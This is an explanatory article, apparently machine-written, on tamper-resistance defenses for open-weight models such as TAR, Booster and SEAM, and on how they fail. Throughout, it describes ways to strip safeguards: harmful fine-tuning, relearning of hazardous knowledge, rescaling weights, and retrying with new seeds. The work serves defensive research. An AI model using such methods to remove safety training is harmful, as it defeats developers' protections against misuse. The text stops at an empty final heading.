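# Defenses trained against a simulated attacker, and how they fail when the attacker changes

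## What it means to train a defense against a simulated attacker

Developers build several kinds of AI safeguard by training against a simulated attack. During training they attack the model, measure the damage, and adjust the model so that the same attack does less damage the next time. After many rounds the simulated attack fails, and they release the model expecting real attacks to fail too. Researchers have used this method on language models meant to resist retraining for harmful ends, on models from which they have tried to remove dangerous knowledge, and on the hidden marks that identify machine-made text and images. However, real attacks may differ from the simulated one, and independent tests have often found much less protection against a slightly different attack.

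### Weights, fine-tuning and what there is to protect

A language model consists of a large collection of numbers, called weights or parameters. If anyone can download them, the model is *open-weight*. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) explain that such models are hard to protect because users can disable any filter shipped with the model, change the weights, and keep copying the file even if the developer later regrets releasing it. In 2025, OpenAI restored the previous version of GPT-4o after an update made it flatter users excessively. It can't recall gpt-oss-120b in this way, because that model's weights are public. Any lasting protection must therefore be built into the weights before release.

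The usual way to change a model's weights is *fine-tuning*, which continues a finished model's training on a smaller dataset chosen for some purpose. Each step takes a few examples, computes a loss (a number that is high when the model predicts the examples badly) and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it. The *learning rate* sets the size of the shift. Practitioners often vary it on a schedule, starting low during a warm-up and reducing it towards the end. A *random seed*, the number that starts the computer's random-number generator, fixes the order of the examples and other chance elements of the run. *LoRA* (low-rank adaptation) is a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources because it trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. An attacker uses these same everyday methods on examples of obedient answers to dangerous requests.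 *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) cites earlier work in which ten such examples were enough to make a model produce harmful responses.

A developer may want to protect a model's refusals or the result of *unlearning*, which is training meant to remove chosen knowledge (the forget set) while keeping the rest (the retain set). The attack on unlearning is *relearning*, which recovers the knowledge by further training. A developer may also want to protect a *watermark*, a hidden signal in a model's outputs or weights that a detector can read and an attacker tries to remove. Some watermarks depend on a special procedure for generating text, and Casper and colleagues point out that the user of an open-weight model can switch that procedure off.

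### The two loops

The defender moves first. The attacker moves second, after seeing the released weights. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game, and solving it means solving a *bilevel* problem, one optimization nested inside another. In the vocabulary of *Gradient Methods for Solving Stackelberg Games* (2019), the defender's problem is the upper or outer level and the attacker's is the lower or inner level. Training copies this structure. An *inner loop* plays the attacker, and an *outer loop* plays the defender and changes the model so that the inner loop's attack fails. In general form the defender solves

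$$\min_{\theta}\;\; \lambda_{\text{safe}}\;\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mathcal{A}_{\text{train}}}\big[\,L_{\text{safe}}(a(\theta))\,\big]\;+\;\lambda_{\text{use}}\,L_{\text{use}}(\theta).$$

$\theta$ stands for the model's weights. An attack $a$ takes those weights and returns altered ones, $a(\theta)$, with its data, learning rate, number of steps and other settings already chosen. The set $\mathcal{A}_{\text{train}}$ holds the attacks that the defender simulates, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over attacks drawn from it. The safety loss $L_{\text{safe}}$ is high when the attacked model is dangerous. $L_{\text{use}}$ is high when the unattacked model has become less useful. The two positive numbers $\lambda$ weight safety against usefulness. For a watermark in images or text, $a$ alters the output instead of the weights, and $L_{\text{safe}}$ measures how badly the detector then reads the mark.

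Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, wrote the objective of their defense TAR in essentially this form. They explain that without the usefulness term, a developer could resist tampering by overwriting the weights with noise. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* instead treats usefulness as a constraint, so the defender minimizes the attack's success rate after fine-tuning, subject to a minimum score on ordinary tasks. It also states that the defender does not know the attacker's dataset, a difficulty the formula above does not show. The defender would like to average over the attacks that will really happen, but averages over $\mathcal{A}_{\text{train}}$ as the best available substitute.

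Some inner loops optimize the attack. They may run several steps of harmful fine-tuning on a copy of the model, so that $a(\theta)$ depends on the defender's current weights. Or they may search a bounded region for the most damaging change $\delta$, which gives an objective of the form $\min_\theta \max_\delta L(\theta+\delta)$. *Perturbed Gradient Descent via Convex Quadratic Approximation for Nonconvex Bilevel Optimization* (2025) notes that a bilevel problem reduces to this min-max form when the attacker's loss is exactly the negative of the defender's. In harmful fine-tuning, the two losses need not be opposites. The attacker may be lowering the prediction error on harmful answers while the defender trains for refusals.

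Other inner loops only sample random disturbances. A watermark trainer, for instance, can apply a random crop, blur or amount of noise to the image and train the detector on the result. The disturbance does not respond to the defense, so this training prepares the watermark for typical damage but does not simulate an attacker searching for the worst case. In the broad sense, a *bilevel defense* is any defense with an outer loop around an inner loop of either kind.

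Some defenses against harmful fine-tuning have no inner loop. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) sorted fifteen defenses by the form of their loss and found four templates. Two are the optimizing forms just described. The other two don't simulate an attacker. One removes useful structure from the model's internal activations on harmful text, and the other makes the model lose general ability as it learns harmful behavior. In their analysis, all four rely on a finite model of the attacker.

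An optimizing inner loop is expensive, because the outer loop must work out how the loss after the attack responds to a change in the weights before it. The exact answer requires tracing that change through every inner step. A common shortcut computes the gradient (the direction of steepest change in the loss) at the attacked weights and applies it to the original ones, as though the attack were a fixed displacement. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* bounds the resulting relative error $\sigma$ when the simulation runs for $T_{\text{train}}$ steps and the real attack for a larger number, $T_{\text{test}}$:

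$$\sigma \;\le\; \eta\,\big[\,M_{-}T_{\text{test}} + M_{+}G\,(T_{\text{test}}-T_{\text{train}})\,\big] + O(\eta^2).$$

The learning rate is $\eta$. The constants $M_-$ and $M_+$ limit how quickly the gradients of the attacker's and the defender's losses can change, and $G$ limits the size of the attacker's gradient relative to the defender's. The term with $M_-$ is the error from the shortcut, and it remains even if the simulation runs to full length. The term with $M_+$ grows with every step the simulation leaves out. This is an upper bound for small learning rates, so the actual error may be smaller. It also assumes that the defender and attacker share a dataset and a learning rate, so it doesn't cover many other ways the defender could guess wrong about the attacker.

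### A defense with one weight

A model with a single weight $w$ shows what can go wrong. Suppose the attacker wants to bring $w$ to zero and minimizes the loss $(h/2)w^2$, a bowl whose curvature is $h$. The slope at $w$ is $hw$, so one step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ replaces $w$ by

$$w-\eta h w=(1-\eta h)\,w.$$

Starting from $w=1$, the attacker reaches $w=(1-\eta h)^t$ after $t$ steps. If $\eta h$ is between 0 and 2, $w$ shrinks toward zero. If it is above 2, each step overshoots zero and ends farther from it than it began. The defender cannot control how the attacker trains, but can choose the curvature $h$ before release.

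If the simulated attacker uses $\eta=0.1$, any $h$ above 20 makes the attack diverge. Suppose the defender settles on $h=25$. Each step then multiplies $w$ by $-1.5$, and $|w|$ is about 58 after ten steps, so the defense does very well on the measure used in training. But an attacker with $\eta=0.01$ multiplies $w$ by 0.75 at each step and reaches about 0.056 after ten. With $\eta=0.04$ the factor is exactly zero, and the attacker reaches $w=0$ in one step.

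| $\lvert w\rvert$ after ten steps | $\eta=0.1$ (simulated) | $\eta=0.04$ | $\eta=0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $h=5$, no defense | 0.001 | 0.11 | 0.60 |
| $h=15$ | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0.20 |
| $h=25$ | 58 | 0 | 0.056 |

A *deviation* is any difference between the simulated attacker and the attacker met in a test. A *threat model* is a description of what an attacker may do, and with what access and budget. A defense *overfits to the attacker* when it is robust to the simulated attacker but much less robust to a deviation within the same threat model. The choice $h=25$ overfits. The choice $h=15$ is weak rather than overfit, because the simulated attacker succeeds as easily as if there were no defense. Both choices fail at $\eta=0.01$, so testing only at that value would not show which one overfits.

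In the right-hand column, the defended model with $h=25$ does worse against the slow attacker than the undefended one, because steeper sides make small steps more productive. Overfitting to the simulated attacker can therefore leave a model more vulnerable to a different attacker than it would be with no defense.

Real models have billions of weights, and the loss curves differently in each direction. On a quadratic, one steep direction is enough to make gradient descent diverge. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) gives an example with curvatures of 20 and 1 and a learning rate of 0.11, where the threshold $2/\eta$ is about 18. Descent converges along the shallow direction and diverges along the steep one. Neural networks can behave differently. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (2024) describes training that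 crosses the threshold and starts to oscillate but does not diverge, because the curvature settles around $2/\eta$. A defense that relies on divergence may therefore fail.

Defenses for language models can also be sensitive to the attacker's learning rate. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) ran relearning attacks at several rates on ten earlier defenses. They measured recovery on WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark used as a proxy for hazardous knowledge, where random guessing scores 25%. At a rate of $10^{-6}$, TAR kept accuracy on the biology questions at about 31% through 510 steps. At five times that rate, accuracy passed 60% after about 126 steps (the undefended model needed 30). A larger learning rate broke the defense here, whereas the one-weight model's defense failed at a smaller one. The quadratic therefore shows how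 a defense can depend on the attacker's settings, but it can't be used to predict which setting will break a given model.

### Guarantees against one attack and against many

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, make the distinction exact. They define an attack by the weights it trains, its optimizer, its rule for step sizes and its random sampling. Its *hitting time* $\tau$ is the number of steps it needs to bring the average loss on the attacker's data down to a chosen threshold, and is infinite if it never gets there. A guarantee is a lower bound $B$ on hitting time. An *attack-relative guarantee* holds for one specified attack $A$, so that $B\le\tau(A)$. A *robust guarantee* holds for every attack in a stated family $\mathfrak{A}$, which means

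$$B \;\le\; \inf_{A\in\mathfrak{A}}\tau(A),$$

where $\inf$ picks out the fastest attack in the family.

The one-weight attack counts as successful once $|w|$ falls to 0.1. With $h=25$, the simulated attacker's hitting time is infinite, so the attack-relative guarantee is the strongest possible. The hitting time is nine steps at $\eta=0.01$ and one step at $\eta=0.04$. The best robust guarantee for the family of these three attackers is therefore one step, which is useless because any attack that has not already succeeded needs at least one step.

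A defender can do better by planning for a range of learning rates. If no attacker can usefully go below $\eta=0.001$, then $h=2{,}500$ gives a factor of $-1.5$ at that rate and one even worse for the attacker at every higher rate. Such a floor is plausible. Rosati and colleagues reported in a February 2026 study that many language models fail to learn at rates below about $10^{-6}$. Their defense, SpecDef, raises a model's curvature without changing its outputs until the workable rates fall below the floor.

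But the guarantee covers only attackers in that family. Suppose the attacker writes $w=u/50$ and trains $u$ instead. The loss $(2{,}500/2)w^2$ becomes $u^2/2$, the curvature drops from 2,500 to 1, and a learning rate of 1 succeeds in a single step. The released model behaves exactly as before, because the attacker has changed only the coordinates used for training. In a transformer, the standard design for language models, an attacker can do something similar by multiplying one matrix in each attention unit by a constant and dividing its partner by the same constant. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues prove that if a bound rests on a quantity that such rescaling does not change, it cannot exceed the hitting time of the fastest rescaled version. They also used rescaling to speed up recovery on real language models. SpecDef has a corresponding weakness. Its designers acknowledge that an informed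 attacker can undo the defense by adding layers, with overhead that grows linearly with the size of the model.

Bilevel training alone provides neither guarantee. It yields evidence about the attacks in $\mathcal{A}_{\text{train}}$, usually a measured success rate, and this evidence is attack-relative at best.

### How attackers differ from the simulation

The mildest deviation is to run the same attack again with another random seed, so that only *chance* changes the result. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, found that repetition alone could break two published defenses. An attacker who holds the weights can retry at will and keep the best result. If a single run succeeds with probability $p$, at least one of $n$ independent runs succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^n$, so a defense that stops 70% of runs will stop five in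 a row only about 17% of the time.

A deviation in *settings* keeps the method of attack but changes its details: the learning rate, its schedule, the dataset, the number of steps, or the use of LoRA instead of training all the weights. The quadratic example is one such deviation. The simplest is training for longer, which Zloczower and colleagues single out because the attacker chooses the training budget after the defender has fixed the weights.

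In a deviation of *class*, the attacker uses a method other than fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues list methods known to impair a model's safety, including deleting some of its weights (pruning), merging it with another model, storing its weights at lower precision (quantization) and interfering with its internal activations. They observe that existing adversarial defenses are each trained against only a narrow class of tampering. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that people who run a model on their own machines may not need to change its weights, since manipulating prompts or internal representations takes far fewer resources.

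Whether a successful attack of another class counts as overfitting depends on what the developer claimed. Tamirisa and colleagues, for example, designed TAR against an attacker who has unrestricted access to the weights but a limited computing budget, such as 500 steps of fine-tuning. They left out attacks through prompts, so a prompt that gets past TAR does not refute their claim. Qi and colleagues compare this with the certification of safes, where a TL-15 rating means that the safe withstands an expert with common burglary tools for fifteen minutes. They accept a narrow claim as long as the developer states its limits and tests everything it covers. A developer worried mainly about users who remove safeguards by accident can reasonably accept a narrower claim than one worried about a determined adversary, who will vary the attack until it works.

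## How models are trained to resist harmful fine-tuning

The earliest defenses of this kind aimed only to make the released model such a bad starting point for a harmful task that fine-tuning it would save an attacker no time or money over training a model from scratch. An attacker could still train one from scratch, but that is usually slow and expensive.

### Making the model a bad starting point

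Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Destructing Models*, gave this aim a formula. Let $M$ be a score on the harmful task, $D_n$ a set of $n$ training examples, and $\mathcal{F}$ the set of fine-tuning procedures that the attacker can afford to try. The head start that pretrained weights $\theta$ give over random weights $\theta_r$ is

$$\mathcal{E}_n(\theta)=\max_{f\in\mathcal{F}} M\big(f(\theta,D_n)\big)-\max_{f\in\mathcal{F}} M\big(f(\theta_r,D_n)\big).$$

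A fully blocked model gives the attacker a head start of zero or less. Using the maxima assumes that the attacker has the best procedure in the set, which is a stricter standard than the average over attacks that some later work reports.

Meta-learned adversarial censoring (MLAC) trains a model against a simulated fine-tuning attack. In each round, the inner loop copies the model, attaches a small output layer for the harmful task, and fine-tunes both for $K$ steps. The outer loop measures the harmful-task loss after each step and changes the original weights to raise the average of these losses, while lowering the loss on a task that the model should keep. MLAC also trains the attacker's learning rate and the starting values of the output layer, so the simulated attack grows stronger as the defense does.

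Henderson and colleagues tested MLAC on BERT-tiny, a very small language model, using a collection of professional biographies. They wanted the model to recognize a person's profession but not their gender. Pronouns made gender so easy to learn that a model with random weights managed it from ten examples, so the researchers replaced all pronouns with "they" and "their". They gave the attacker 50 trials to search for the best learning rate, batch size, number of steps and which layers to freeze. The protected model learned gender no better than a model with random weights. Simulating 16 attacker steps during MLAC training was enough to achieve this, although the attacker in the test trained for up to 1,000. A version with no simulated steps gave no protection.

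This test varied the attacker's settings but drew the attacker's and defender's examples from the same dataset. Henderson and colleagues left for later work both other datasets and fine-tuning methods that use less compute by training small added modules.

*SOPHON* (Deng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to image classifiers and to diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise. Its simulated attacker fine-tunes the whole network for 50 steps with Adam, a widely used optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight. The attacker draws its learning rate at random from five values between $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-2}$ and its batch size from five values between 50 and 250. It sometimes resets the network's last layer before fine-tuning. Training alternates between rounds that suppress the forbidden task and rounds that restore the permitted one.

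In the main experiment, the permitted task was to classify ImageNette, a set of ten easy image categories, and the forbidden task was to classify CIFAR-10, another set of ten. An attacker who fine-tuned the unprotected model for 20 passes through the data reached about 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and one who trained a new model reached 62.7%. Fine-tuning the SOPHON-protected model gave between 10.4% and 15.2%, where guessing would give 10%. Accuracy on ImageNette fell only from 99.6% to 96.2%.

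These headline figures came from an attacker who used the Momentum optimizer, while the simulation used Adam. When Deng and colleagues attacked with Adam for 50 epochs, accuracy on CIFAR-10 reached 75.6%. With Adadelta, another adaptive optimizer, it reached 78.8%. These results are 10 to 13 points better than training a new model, but took what they estimate to be ten times the effort. By their definition, the attack was a partial success, because fine-tuning the protected model beat training from scratch but did not beat fine-tuning the original. The defense had slowed this attacker down, and the 20-epoch test had stopped too early to show the recovery.

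### What the outer loop should maximize

A defender who wants an attacker to fail might simply train the model to maximize the attacker's loss. For classifiers and language models this is usually cross-entropy, $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. The trouble is that cross-entropy has no upper limit. Deng and colleagues show what follows from this. The gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the model's raw score for a class is

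$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i}=\hat y_i-y_i,$$

where $\hat y_i$ is the predicted probability of class $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The worse the prediction, the larger the gradient. Ordinary training moves toward good predictions, so its steps shrink as it succeeds. A defender who climbs the same loss takes larger steps the further the climb has gone, and training easily diverges. In several of their runs the loss ended as an invalid number.

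One defense uses losses whose gradients shrink as the defense succeeds. The first, inverse cross-entropy, minimizes $-\log(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives the correct class, and its gradient fades as $p$ approaches zero. The second pushes the model toward equal probability for all $C$ classes. Its gradient is $\hat y_i-1/C$, where $\hat y_i$ is the predicted probability of class $i$, so it reaches zero when the probabilities are equal. More than 200 training runs with these two losses showed no instability.

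Henderson and colleagues had found a different problem with the same loss. In a task with two answers, a model can maximize its loss by always giving the wrong one, but an attacker can then recover the right answers by swapping the labels. MLAC therefore optimally rescales the simulated attacker's predictions before measuring the loss, so that the defender gains nothing from swapped labels.

### TAR step by step

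TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), which Tamirisa and colleagues published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, brought this kind of training to language models with billions of weights. They used it to restrict biosecurity knowledge in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta.

1. *Install an ordinary safeguard.* The defender trains the model so that its internal activations on the forget set point toward random vectors, with one fixed vector for each token (a word or piece of a word). A second loss term preserves the model's predictions on other text.
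2. *Simulate an attack.* The inner loop copies the weights and fine-tunes them for 64 steps. It chooses among six attackers, which combine three data plans with two learning rates, $2\times10^{-5}$ and $4\times10^{-5}$. Two of the plans use different collections of biology text, and the third starts on harmless text and switches to biology partway through. Every attacker trains all the weights with AdamW, a variant of Adam, in batches of 64 and without a warm-up.
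3. *Measure the damage along the way.* At intervals, for example every fourth step, the defender computes a tamper-resistance loss on a batch of text that the simulated attacker has not trained on. One 64-step run thus stands in for many attacks of different lengths, which would be too expensive to run separately.
4. *Measure what the model should keep.* A retain loss combines the prediction error on harmless text with the distance between the model's activations on that text and those of the model from step 1.
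5. *Update the original weights.* The outer loop discards the attacked copy, adds the two gradients with their chosen weightings, and takes one step. It then returns to step 2. The biosecurity model went through 750 rounds, or about 48,000 simulated fine-tuning steps.

In symbols, with $a_t(\theta)$ for the weights after $t$ steps of attack $a$ and $S$ for the set of steps at which the defender measures, the objective is

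$$\min_\theta\;\lambda_{\text{TR}}\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mathcal{A}_{\text{train}}}\Big[-\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{t\in S}H\big(a_t(\theta)\big)\Big]+\lambda_{\text{retain}}\Big[L_{\text{LM}}(\theta)+\lVert z_\theta-z_{\theta_0}\rVert^2\Big].$$

$H$ is the average entropy of the model's next-token predictions on biology text. Entropy measures how evenly a prediction spreads its probability, from zero when the model is certain of one token to a maximum when all tokens are equally likely. $L_{\text{LM}}$ is the ordinary prediction error on harmless text, $z_\theta$ denotes the activations on that text, and $\theta_0$ denotes the weights after step 1. For biosecurity, $\lambda_{\text{TR}}$ was 4 and $\lambda_{\text{retain}}$ was 1. The outer loop uses the first-order shortcut, which treats the attack as a fixed displacement of the weights.

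Step 1 mainly affects the model's behavior before an attack. Before any tampering, the finished model answered 47.3% of the WMDP biosecurity questions correctly without step 1 and 28.1% with it. After the attacks, the two versions scored almost the same, at 35.5% and 35.2%. Used alone, the step-1 safeguard lowered accuracy to 27.3%, but fine-tuning attacks raised it to 61.6%. Almost all the tamper resistance therefore came from the simulated attacks.

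### Why entropy held the attacker's loss up

Tamirisa and colleagues first tried to maximize the attacker's cross-entropy, as Henderson and colleagues had done. The attacker's loss rose sharply at the start of each simulated run, then quickly fell and stayed low for the remaining steps. When they maximized entropy instead, the loss eventually stayed high through all 64 steps.

Suppose, for simplicity, that the defender measures cross-entropy twice, once early in the attack and once late, and maximizes the average. An early loss of 20 and a late loss of 2 average to 11, which looks like a strong defense, but the attacker keeps the final model, whose loss is only 2. Maximizing entropy instead avoids this problem because entropy has an upper limit. Llama-3 has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so the entropy of a prediction cannot exceed $\log 128{,}256\approx 11.76$, and the average can approach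 that limit only if both measurements do. A model that gives every token the same probability also has a cross-entropy of $\log 128{,}256$ on any text, so high entropy at every measured step keeps the attacker's loss high at those steps too.

This can't be the whole explanation, because Tamirisa and colleagues capped the cross-entropy in their comparison. The label-swapping problem may also play a part. A model can have a high cross-entropy because it gives the right token a very low probability, which requires some information about which token is right. A uniform prediction contains no such information. Tamirisa and colleagues offer mostly empirical evidence for entropy and no proof that it must work better.

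"Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs", which introduced TAR, also adapted two earlier methods, MLAC and SOPHON, to Llama-3-8B. With the MLAC version, which used capped cross-entropy, biosecurity accuracy returned to 50.6% on average after the attacks. The SOPHON version resisted the attacks but ruined the model, which scored 27.2% on general-knowledge questions where guessing would score 25%. This is weak evidence against SOPHON's design as a whole, because the adaptation used only one of its two losses, inverse cross-entropy. The other loss, which pushes predictions toward a uniform distribution, is much closer to what TAR does.

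### TAR's results on Llama-3-8B

Tamirisa and colleagues attacked the biosecurity model in 26 ways and the chemical and cybersecurity models in 24 ways, running each attack with three random seeds. Attacks lasted 500 steps by default, nearly eight times as long as the simulated attack. They compared TAR with several unlearning methods that don't simulate an attacker, including RMU, which disrupts the model's activations on hazardous text. They measured general knowledge by accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, after excluding subjects related to the restricted topic.

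| | General knowledge before attack | WMDP before attack | WMDP after attacks (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Biosecurity:** no defense | 67.3% | 70.5% | 70.5% |
| RMU | 65.8% | 31.2% | 64.9% |
| TAR | 54.7% | 28.1% | 35.2% |
| **Chemical security:** no defense | 68.2% | 47.8% | 47.8% |
| RMU | 67.6% | 27.5% | 46.0% |
| TAR | 56.5% | 28.4% | 27.1% |
| **Cybersecurity:** no defense | 68.2% | 46.4% | 46.4% |
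| RMU | 66.8% | 29.5% | 42.2% |
| TAR | 60.7% | 23.6% | 28.6% |

RMU and TAR perform similarly before the attacks, but afterwards RMU has lost nearly all its effect, while TAR has kept most of it. TAR also reduces general knowledge, by 12.6 points in the biosecurity model. The defender can trade some resistance to attacks for better general knowledge by lowering $\lambda_{\text{TR}}$. With $\lambda_{\text{TR}}$ at 1 instead of 4, general knowledge was 62.5% and biosecurity accuracy after the attacks was 39.9%.

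The averages depend on which attacks were tested. The 26 biosecurity attacks covered several optimizers, schedules and batch sizes, as well as a hazardous biology dataset that the defender had not used. But they used only three learning rates, two of which were also used in the simulation. Just two of the attacks used LoRA, and two others trained only on harmless text. An attacker would also pick the most successful of the 26, so the average understates the danger. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledged that robustness varied against LoRA-type attacks and at some learning rates outside the training range. They attributed this to the choice of simulated attackers and expected later work to fix it easily. Independent tests have since found further gaps.

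The table shows revised figures. After the first release, Tamirisa and colleagues discovered that their harmless training data contained a good deal of hazardous text, which had left the model open to attacks through prompts. They also found that a software library had been overriding their random seeds, so the test attacks had presented examples only in orders the model had already seen in the simulation. After correcting both faults, they found that the defense held for 500 steps under different orders, but that in runs of 1,000 steps the results began to vary with the order, which the seed fault had hidden.

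Tamirisa and colleagues report that when TAR withstands an attack, the attacker's model has low accuracy on general questions as well as biosecurity ones. They regard this as the attacker's problem, but it could also hurt an honest user whose data includes some restricted text. Fine-tuning still works on data without restricted text. Training on economics texts raised the biosecurity model's economics score from 59.7% to 64.7%, while its WMDP accuracy rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%.

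TAR did much less to protect refusals. Here the simulated attacker trains for 64 steps on harmful answers, and the outer loop uses a preference loss, which is low when the attacked model still favors a refusal over a harmful answer. To test this, five attackers each trained for ten epochs on 541 examples of compliance with harmful requests. Jailbreak prompts, which try to get around a model's refusals, then succeeded 63.9% of the time on the TAR model and 72.5% on the ordinary Llama model. Before any tampering, they had succeeded more often on the TAR model (31.4%) than on the ordinary one (14.7%). TAR also lowered the model's conversation score from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10. One possible reason for the weaker protection is that the preference loss, as Tamirisa and colleagues note, does not necessarily keep the attacker's loss flat.

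### Booster: one simulated step

A 64-step simulation in every round is expensive, and TAR needed eight high-end graphics processors. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Booster*, simulate a single step. Let $L_{\text{align}}$ be the loss on examples of refusals, $L_{\text{harm}}$ the loss on examples of harmful answers, and $g$ the gradient of $L_{\text{harm}}$. Booster solves

$$\min_\theta\;L_{\text{align}}(\theta)+\lambda\Big[L_{\text{harm}}(\theta)-L_{\text{harm}}\Big(\theta-\alpha\frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert}\Big)\Big].$$

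The bracketed term is how much one harmful step of length $\alpha$ would lower the harmful loss. Booster minimizes this reduction rather than maximizing the harmful loss itself, so it avoids the divergence described above. Huang and colleagues had first tried a loss closer to TAR's, which maximized cross-entropy after the step, but the model tended to collapse and repeat a single word.

Huang and colleagues take the gradient of the bracket with the same shortcut as TAR, and the update becomes

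$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\Big[\nabla L_{\text{align}}(\theta)+\lambda\Big(\nabla L_{\text{harm}}(\theta)-\nabla L_{\text{harm}}\Big(\theta-\alpha\frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert}\Big)\Big)\Big].$$

Each round requires three gradients, instead of one as in ordinary training. The whole procedure took 1.86 hours on the hardware used in the paper, compared with 0.54 hours for ordinary safety training.

For small $\alpha$, the bracket is roughly $\alpha\lVert g\rVert$, so Booster in effect shrinks the gradient that the attacker follows. In the one-weight model, the attacker's progress depends only on the product of learning rate and curvature. Reducing the curvature tenfold therefore slows the attacker, but the attacker can regain the original speed by raising the learning rate tenfold.

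Booster's threat model rules out that response. Huang and colleagues assume that a company fine-tunes models on its own servers for paying customers. The attacker is a customer who slips harmful examples into an otherwise harmless dataset, while the company sets the learning rate, the optimizer and the number of epochs. This attacker has far less freedom than one who has downloaded the weights. Booster also assumes that the company has harmful examples like the attacker's. In the experiments, both sets came from BeaverTails, a public collection of harmful questions and answers.

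Within this threat model, Booster works well against small attacks. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a protected Llama-2-7B on 1,000 examples, a tenth of them harmful and the rest from a task of judging a sentence's sentiment. A classifier then flagged 8.3% of its answers to harmful questions as unsafe, compared with 33.7% for a model with ordinary safety training. With 2,500 examples in the same proportions, the figures rose to 50.9% and 75.3%. Booster also helped less when the customer's innocent examples were general instructions instead of sentiment judgments, lowering the share of unsafe answers only from 40.7% to 36.7%.

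The defense can also fail if the simulated step, $\alpha$, is too long. Huang and colleagues found that the share of unsafe answers was 4.7% with $\alpha=0.01$, 8.3% with $\alpha=0.1$ and 72.4% with $\alpha=0.5$, compared with 31.8% with no simulated step. They suggest that a step as long as 0.5 makes training unstable and no longer resembles what real fine-tuning does.

### SEAM: gradients that oppose each other

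In *Self-Destructive Language Models*, Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025) address the attacker that Booster leaves out, who has the weights and can choose any learning rate. Their method, SEAM, lets the attacker change the model but tries to make a successful attack useless by ensuring that the change ruins the model's general abilities.

Let $g_a$ be the gradient of the loss on harmful examples and $g_b$ the gradient of the loss on harmless ones. An attacker who takes a small step $-\eta g_a$ changes the harmless loss by about

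$$-\eta\,g_a\cdot g_b=-\eta\,\lVert g_a\rVert\,\lVert g_b\rVert\cos(g_a,g_b).$$

If the two gradients point in similar directions, the cosine is positive and the harmless loss falls as well, so the attack costs the model nothing. If they point in opposite directions, every bit of progress on the harmful task makes the model worse at ordinary ones. SEAM trains for the second case by minimizing

$$L(\theta)=L_{\text{ul}}(\theta)+\alpha L_{\text{up}}(\theta)+\beta\cos\big(g_a(\theta),g_b(\theta)\big).$$

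Minimizing $L_{\text{ul}}$ raises the loss on harmful answers, so that the attacker needs more steps and does more damage along the way. Wang and colleagues apply a logarithm to this term to keep it from destroying the model during training. $L_{\text{up}}$ is the loss on refusals of harmful requests. Training on the cosine directly would require second derivatives, which take a lot of computation. They instead shift the weights slightly in a chosen direction, measure how the gradients change, and divide by the size of the shift.

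SEAM compares gradients at the released weights rather than simulating fine-tuning, and nothing in its formula guarantees that the gradients will still oppose each other once an attacker has changed those weights. Whether they do has to be tested by experiment. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 1,000 harmful examples for 250 steps, repeating each attack with 20 random seeds. They measured harmfulness as the average score a classifier gave the model's answers, and general ability as the average accuracy on four standard tests, which was about 51% before the attacks.

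| Attacker's learning rate | Harmfulness, no defense | Harmfulness, SEAM | General ability, SEAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2\times10^{-5}$ | 47.3% | 2.6% | 47.9% |
| $5\times10^{-5}$ | 77.5% | 3.1% | 42.7% |
| $8\times10^{-5}$ | 80.4% | 5.5% | 39.3% |
| $1\times10^{-4}$ | 78.8% | 0.2% | 25.8% |
| $2\times10^{-4}$ | 79.5% | 0.0% | 26.6% |

At the lowest learning rate the attack hardly works, and at the two highest the defended model scores close to chance on some of the tests. The undefended model's general ability stayed at about 50% at every rate, so a high learning rate alone does not explain the collapse. The collapse disappeared when Wang and colleagues removed the cosine term.

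They count an attack as successful if harmfulness exceeds 10% while general ability stays above 30%. They report that none of the attacks in their main set met this standard, but an attack in another experiment did. In that experiment, they trained SEAM on seven of the fourteen categories of harm in BeaverTails and attacked it with the other seven. The gentlest attack, which used the lowest learning rate, raised harmfulness to 11.7% and left general ability at 49.7%. The breach is small, and an undefended model scored 27.1% for harmfulness under the same attack, but changing the data alone was enough to cause it.

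SEAM's deterrent also depends on the attacker valuing the abilities the model would lose. Someone who wants help with a single dangerous project may not mind if the model forgets everything else. An attacker who does mind could try to protect those abilities by training on harmless examples alongside the harmful ones. Wang and colleagues tested a version of this attack and report that the defense held, but they leave for future work attacks that pursue one specific harmful task while preserving the model's other skills.

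Wang and colleagues describe two newer methods that build on the same ideas. CTRAP (2025) simulates one harmful training step, as Booster does, and trains the model to produce a fixed token over and over after that step. Token Buncher (2026) extends self-destruction to harmful reinforcement learning, in which the attacker rewards the model for harmful answers instead of giving it examples to copy. MLAC, SOPHON, TAR, Booster and SEAM all model an attacker who trains on examples.

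## What happened when the fine-tuning differed from the simulation

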